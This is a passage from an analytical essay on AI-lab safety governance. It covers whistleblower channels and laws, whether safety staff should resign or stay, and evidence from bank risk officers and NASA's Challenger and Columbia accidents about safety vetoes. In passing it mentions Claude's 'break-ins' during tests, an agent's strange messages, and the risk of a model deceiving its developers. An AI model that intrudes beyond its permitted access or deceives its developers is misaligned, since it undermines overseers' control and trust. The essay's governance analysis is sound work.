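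AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. The channel also covers less whenever Anthropic loosens the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before February 2026, an employee could have reported a failure to pause when the policy required it. Under version 3.0, the same decision might not be a breach that an employee could report.

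SB 53 solves part of this problem. It protects certain employees who report a reasonable belief that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly.

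The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety staff should qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon probably would not, nor would an engineer who happened to notice an agent's strange messages. The act also does not protect posts on social media. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it protects reports of suspected legal violations, not reports of danger alone.

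European law protects a wider range of people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. It is less clear how much the directive would help a researcher in San Francisco whose employer's only EU presence is a subsidiary in Ireland.

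| Route | Who can use it | What they can report | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance process | Staff, and apparently some research partners | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | None; the board's quarterly updates are private |
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Staff | Suspected breaches of law or company policy, including on safety | None |
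| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of the act | None yet; the attorney general's annual summaries begin in 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and former staff | Violations of EU law, including the AI Act | None involving a frontier company's safety staff |

The best-known disclosures came through other routes. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from talking to federal regulators. The OpenAI employees who said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki went to a reporter and relied on anonymity instead of a legal right. Staff may find the press faster or not trust the official channels. But those channels are meant to be confidential, so some problems could have been settled there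 without outsiders hearing about them.

### Is it better to leave or to stay?

A safety researcher who leaves gives up any influence over later decisions. Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance of changing each of the 20 important decisions her company will make over the next two years. If she stays, she can expect to change one. If she leaves and her successor has a 3% chance each time, the successor can expect to change 0.6, which is 0.4 fewer. If the company doesn't replace her, or replaces her with someone who never objects, the expected loss is one changed decision. A public resignation has to achieve more than its expected loss to be worthwhile.

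Staff who resign also lose the ability to threaten resignation. Paul Christiano, for example, could resign from OpenAI's safety committee in protest only once. When several critics leave together, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did in May 2024, the remaining staff lose allies as well as expertise.

The argument for leaving is that respected safety staff make a company look more responsible than it is. Recruits, customers and officials may assume that someone like Hubinger would not work there if the danger were out of control. His reply to Coxon weakened that assumption because he said publicly what his employer lacked. The Next Web describes the resignation and the reply as two honest responses to the same dilemma, since both men believe the risk is real and neither thinks one company can remove it by stopping.

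A critic can therefore stay without vouching for the company, provided she can speak freely, which may require more than formal permission. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, he stressed that he spoke only for himself, but he still showed the post to communications staff there and at his previous employer before publishing it. That was a reasonable courtesy, but if every employee did the same, the public would hear less about their disagreements with the company.

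Amodei makes a similar argument for the company as a whole. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, an outside critic who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its warnings, including enormous computing deals and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively from the frontier. He accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins on misconfigured tests, but the criticism did not change the company's strategy.

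Staff who stay to keep their influence may never find a good time to leave. Hirschman described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but remained in government. Their superiors got used to their objections, which everyone could predict and discount, and the worse the war went, the more these officials felt they were needed. When a safety researcher takes a job, she can guard against this by writing down what would make her resign and giving a copy to a friend outside the company who will ask about it each year.

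## Does giving safety staff a veto work in banks and spaceflight?

A researcher who could stop a launch would have less reason to consider resigning over it. Few people at AI companies have that right, and there is no public record of anyone using it against a chief executive's wishes. For decades, banks and NASA have employed people to say no, and economists and accident investigators have studied the results. Bank risk officers seldom have a veto over everything their bank does, so studies of them mostly measure their rank and independence. Spaceflight comes closer to a true veto, because a countdown normally stops if one responsible person objects.

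### Did banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

A chief risk officer measures risk across a bank's businesses and tries to keep it within limits. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six measures into an index of each bank's risk management. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

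The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical gap between one bank and the average) had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the next year, depending on the statistical method. These reductions are relative, so an average loss of 4.7% would shrink to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

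A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a strong risk officer, without the officer causing the lower risk. There is some evidence for this. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, so their habits seem to have persisted despite the crisis.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this explanation out. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture between banks. They also predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made after 1998, since a bank's own appetite for risk should have little effect on its peers. Stronger risk management was still associated with lower tail risk. But they acknowledge that a bank may become more cautious and strengthen its risk team at the same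 time, which is very hard to distinguish from the risk team making the bank more cautious.

Banks with high scores earned better share returns during the crisis but not in ordinary years, so a chief executive who looked only at the share price would have seen no reason to strengthen the risk officer's position before the crisis.

### Does it matter whom the officer reports to?

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to a bank's share returns. The researchers could determine whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 banks, mostly larger ones, whose shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board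 had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than the rest, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower.

These gaps are very large, but only seven officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two banks that failed for unrelated reasons could have changed the result a great deal. Aebi and colleagues also knew of no valid statistical method for determining whether the reporting line caused the difference. They suggest, plausibly, that a chief executive who wants growth may not pass on a warning that would slow it. They add that a bank with a more independent risk officer may do worse in normal years.

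The same data suggest that a risk committee may not help if it rarely meets. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did 31 points worse than banks without one, but about 5 points better for each meeting the committee held in a year. On those estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year before the bank did better than one with no committee, and the average was about four.

Banks whose boards had more independent directors did no better in the financial crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks towards risks that shareholders liked at the time. So an AI safety officer who reports to the board will gain little if the directors want to launch a product as much as the chief executive does. OpenAI's promise that its directors will consider only the mission when deciding safety questions is therefore more valuable than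 a promise of independence alone.

### What happened when the law required risk officers

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used the law as a natural experiment in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019). They compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the requirements. If committees and officers reduce risk, the first group should have become safer relative to the second. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

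Neither comparison showed that the new committees and officers made banks safer. The researchers later summarised an updated version of the study, which included 120 variations of the analysis, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the variations, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. A few significant results in each direction could easily arise by chance.

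This is better evidence about cause than the earlier studies, because the law made these banks act whether or not they had become more cautious. But it covers only banks that had not wanted a risk committee or officer enough to create one themselves, and some may have treated the requirement as a nuisance. The law told risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from public documents whether they did, or whether they were qualified.

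Balasubramanyan and colleagues see no conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how strong a bank's risk officer was, not just whether it had one. If they are right, a law that only required every AI company to appoint a safety officer would probably change little at the companies that most needed one.

A chief risk officer might make a bank more reckless. Kim Pernell, Frank Dobbin and a colleague studied the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010 for *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). Banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share or a loan) but no more of the safer, traditional ones, according to the University of Toronto's account of the study.

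The researchers offer two explanations. Risk managers had lost status in the prosperous 1990s and won it back by promising higher profits for a given amount of risk, so many of them came to the job enthusiastic about derivatives. Traders' managers also policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk, which the researchers call "organizational licensing". Some of the causation may run the other way, because Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to build stronger risk functions. Organizational licensing is a danger for AI companies too, because an engineer who assumes that the safety team will catch any problem has less reason to look for one.

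### Who controls the measurements?

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when a trading strategy run from London lost it $6 billion in 2012. US Senate investigators later found that the trading unit had breached its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of that year. They also found that the unit had developed a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. Because the unit could change how the bank measured its risk, the limits were not much use in restraining it.

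Risk managers can use the same power for better ends. *How do risk managers become influential?*, by Hall, Mikes and Millo, reports a five-year study of risk managers at two UK-based banks. Earlier research had mostly explained experts' influence by their place in the hierarchy and their personal contacts. Hall and colleagues added a third source, which they call toolmaking: risk managers adopt a tool, use it, and keep adapting it to their organisation.

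As a hypothetical example, a risk manager might persuade each division to estimate its worst plausible loss on a one-page form before the annual budget meeting. Those losses will then come up at the meeting even if she isn't invited. Safety staff who design a launch test gain influence in the same way. The study helps explain why two officers with the same title can have very different effects, but it covered only two banks, and influential risk managers do not necessarily make a bank safer.

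### The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals in the boosters' joints stiffened in the cold. On the coldest previous launch, the seals were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas leaked past some of them. The forecast was much colder, and the engineers did not want to launch below 53°F.

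NASA managers attacked the evidence during a conference call. One said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

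Thiokol had an effective veto that night, but NASA's managers pressed the company until it withdrew its objection. Thiokol had good reason to give way because NASA bought its boosters. The engineers who understood the seals had no veto of their own, since they could speak to NASA only through managers who also had to think about the contract.

The engineers' evidence that temperature affected the seals was not conclusive, because gas had also leaked past them on a much warmer flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that NASA normally required contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that night it required the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

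The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision had never heard about the argument. It thought they would probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call either.

### The pictures that Columbia's engineers never got

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures, but NASA never obtained any pictures. The chair of the mission's management team stopped one request after finding nobody with a formal requirement for the images.

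The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. One drafted an email that called the refusal close to irresponsible, but never sent it. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The board concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

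During Columbia's flight, NASA's safety staff did attend the meetings, but the investigation board found that they went along with the analysis and seldom challenged it. A veto would not have helped them much, because the shuttle had already launched and had to come down eventually. The engineers needed the right to order an inspection without first convincing managers that it would reveal damage.

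### What NASA did with the board's advice

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters that reported to the head of the agency. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found this insufficient, because the safety staff at NASA's centres still got much of their funding from the shuttle programme, whose work they were checking.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The power to define anomalies mattered because foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

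NASA first gave senior engineers under the agency's chief engineer "warrants" over particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became head of NASA in 2005, soon replaced this system with one that runs through the engineering managers at each centre. NASA's later rules keep the technical authorities' funding separate from that of the projects they check. A project manager needs the technical authorities' agreement before accepting certain safety risks, and disputes go up the hierarchy.

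Before the launch of Discovery in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying, because more foam might break off the external fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and the flight went well. Both men accepted the decision, partly because the crew could have taken refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged.

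Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin heard the objection from the people who held it and took public responsibility for rejecting it. Discovery's safe return does not prove that he was right. The case does show that the head of NASA could overrule the agency's most senior safety official.

### One "no-go" holds the rocket

The launch poll works differently from a review meeting. Shortly before liftoff, the launch director asks each station in turn, such as propulsion, guidance and weather, whether it is "go" or "no-go". Each station's staff check their readings against launch commit criteria, limits that engineers wrote down well in advance. A "no-go" holds the countdown until the team resolves the problem and, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, nobody has to win an argument. If time runs out, the team tries again another day.

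The go/no-go poll before a launch makes it easier to refuse. Each person is responsible for something specific and has to say "go" aloud, so silence does not count as agreement. A person who says "no-go" over a breached limit is following a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, and need not accuse a colleague of recklessness. The launch can also usually be postponed. Managers can sometimes waive a limit, but they have to do so knowingly.

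However, a launch poll includes only the people assigned a station in it, and it works best for dangers for which someone has already set a limit. Challenger passed its final poll because Thiokol's managers had withdrawn their engineers' objection to the launch the night before.

### When does a refusal hold?

The clearest lesson from both shuttle accidents is that it matters whether a launch proceeds or waits by default when the evidence is inconclusive. In an invented example, an AI company plans 100 launches, of which 10 are dangerous, and evaluators reach a firm and correct conclusion about half of each group by the deadline. If the company launches unless they have proved danger, it releases 5 dangerous models on time. If it waits until they have proved safety, it releases no dangerous models but delays 45 safe ones. The example shows why executives resist a default of waiting and why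 safety staff need one for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic used such a default for Claude Opus 4's safeguards, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alarms is another. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move past a preset level. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the exchanges set that level while everyone was calm, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic.

An objector also needs protection from the people who want to proceed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's andon cord, which any worker may pull to stop the production line without being punished. Thiokol's engineers had no such protection from their managers, and Thiokol had none from its customer, NASA. An AI safety officer whose bonus depends on a model's launch, or whose boss is responsible for it, is in a similar position. Setting the officer's pay and budget outside the product and research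 divisions would help, as would a direct route to the board.

A safety officer must also be able to investigate. An officer who can veto a launch but cannot demand computing power for another test may end up like Columbia's engineers, who could not justify an investigation without the results it would produce.

### What AI companies cannot copy

Government supervisors can inspect a bank's records, demand changes and restrict its business, so a chief executive who ignores the bank's risk officer may soon have to explain himself to them. Yet the Dodd-Frank study found no benefit from making reluctant banks appoint risk officers, even with this supervision. AI safety officers have far weaker legal support, so a compulsory post will probably achieve less in AI companies, at least until regulators can examine what the officer said and how the company responded. Such oversight could begin with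 a voluntary agreement, as bank supervision did before the law made it binding, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

The lack of agreed measures of AI risk may be a bigger obstacle. Thiokol's engineers could name a minimum launch temperature, and banks can count bad loans and compare losses every year. Nobody has a comparable measure of the chance that a model will deceive its developers or help someone build a weapon. A safety officer's refusal will often depend on judgment, which colleagues can dispute, as NASA's managers disputed the evidence about the seals. Companies can still set some limits that don't require measuring the danger, such as refusing to release a model while a required test is unfinished or a serious incident is unexplained.

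A delayed AI model may also lose customers to a rival, whereas a shuttle held on the pad for a day had no competitor about to launch in its place. Banks before the crisis are a closer comparison. Aebi and colleagues point out that a risk officer who restrained a bank during the boom might have left its shareholders with lower returns than its competitors', and would have struggled to explain this to investors. An officer who did so in 2006 looked wise by the end of 2008, but a safety officer who blocks an AI model, and the directors who decide whether to keep her, may never learn whether it would have caused harm.
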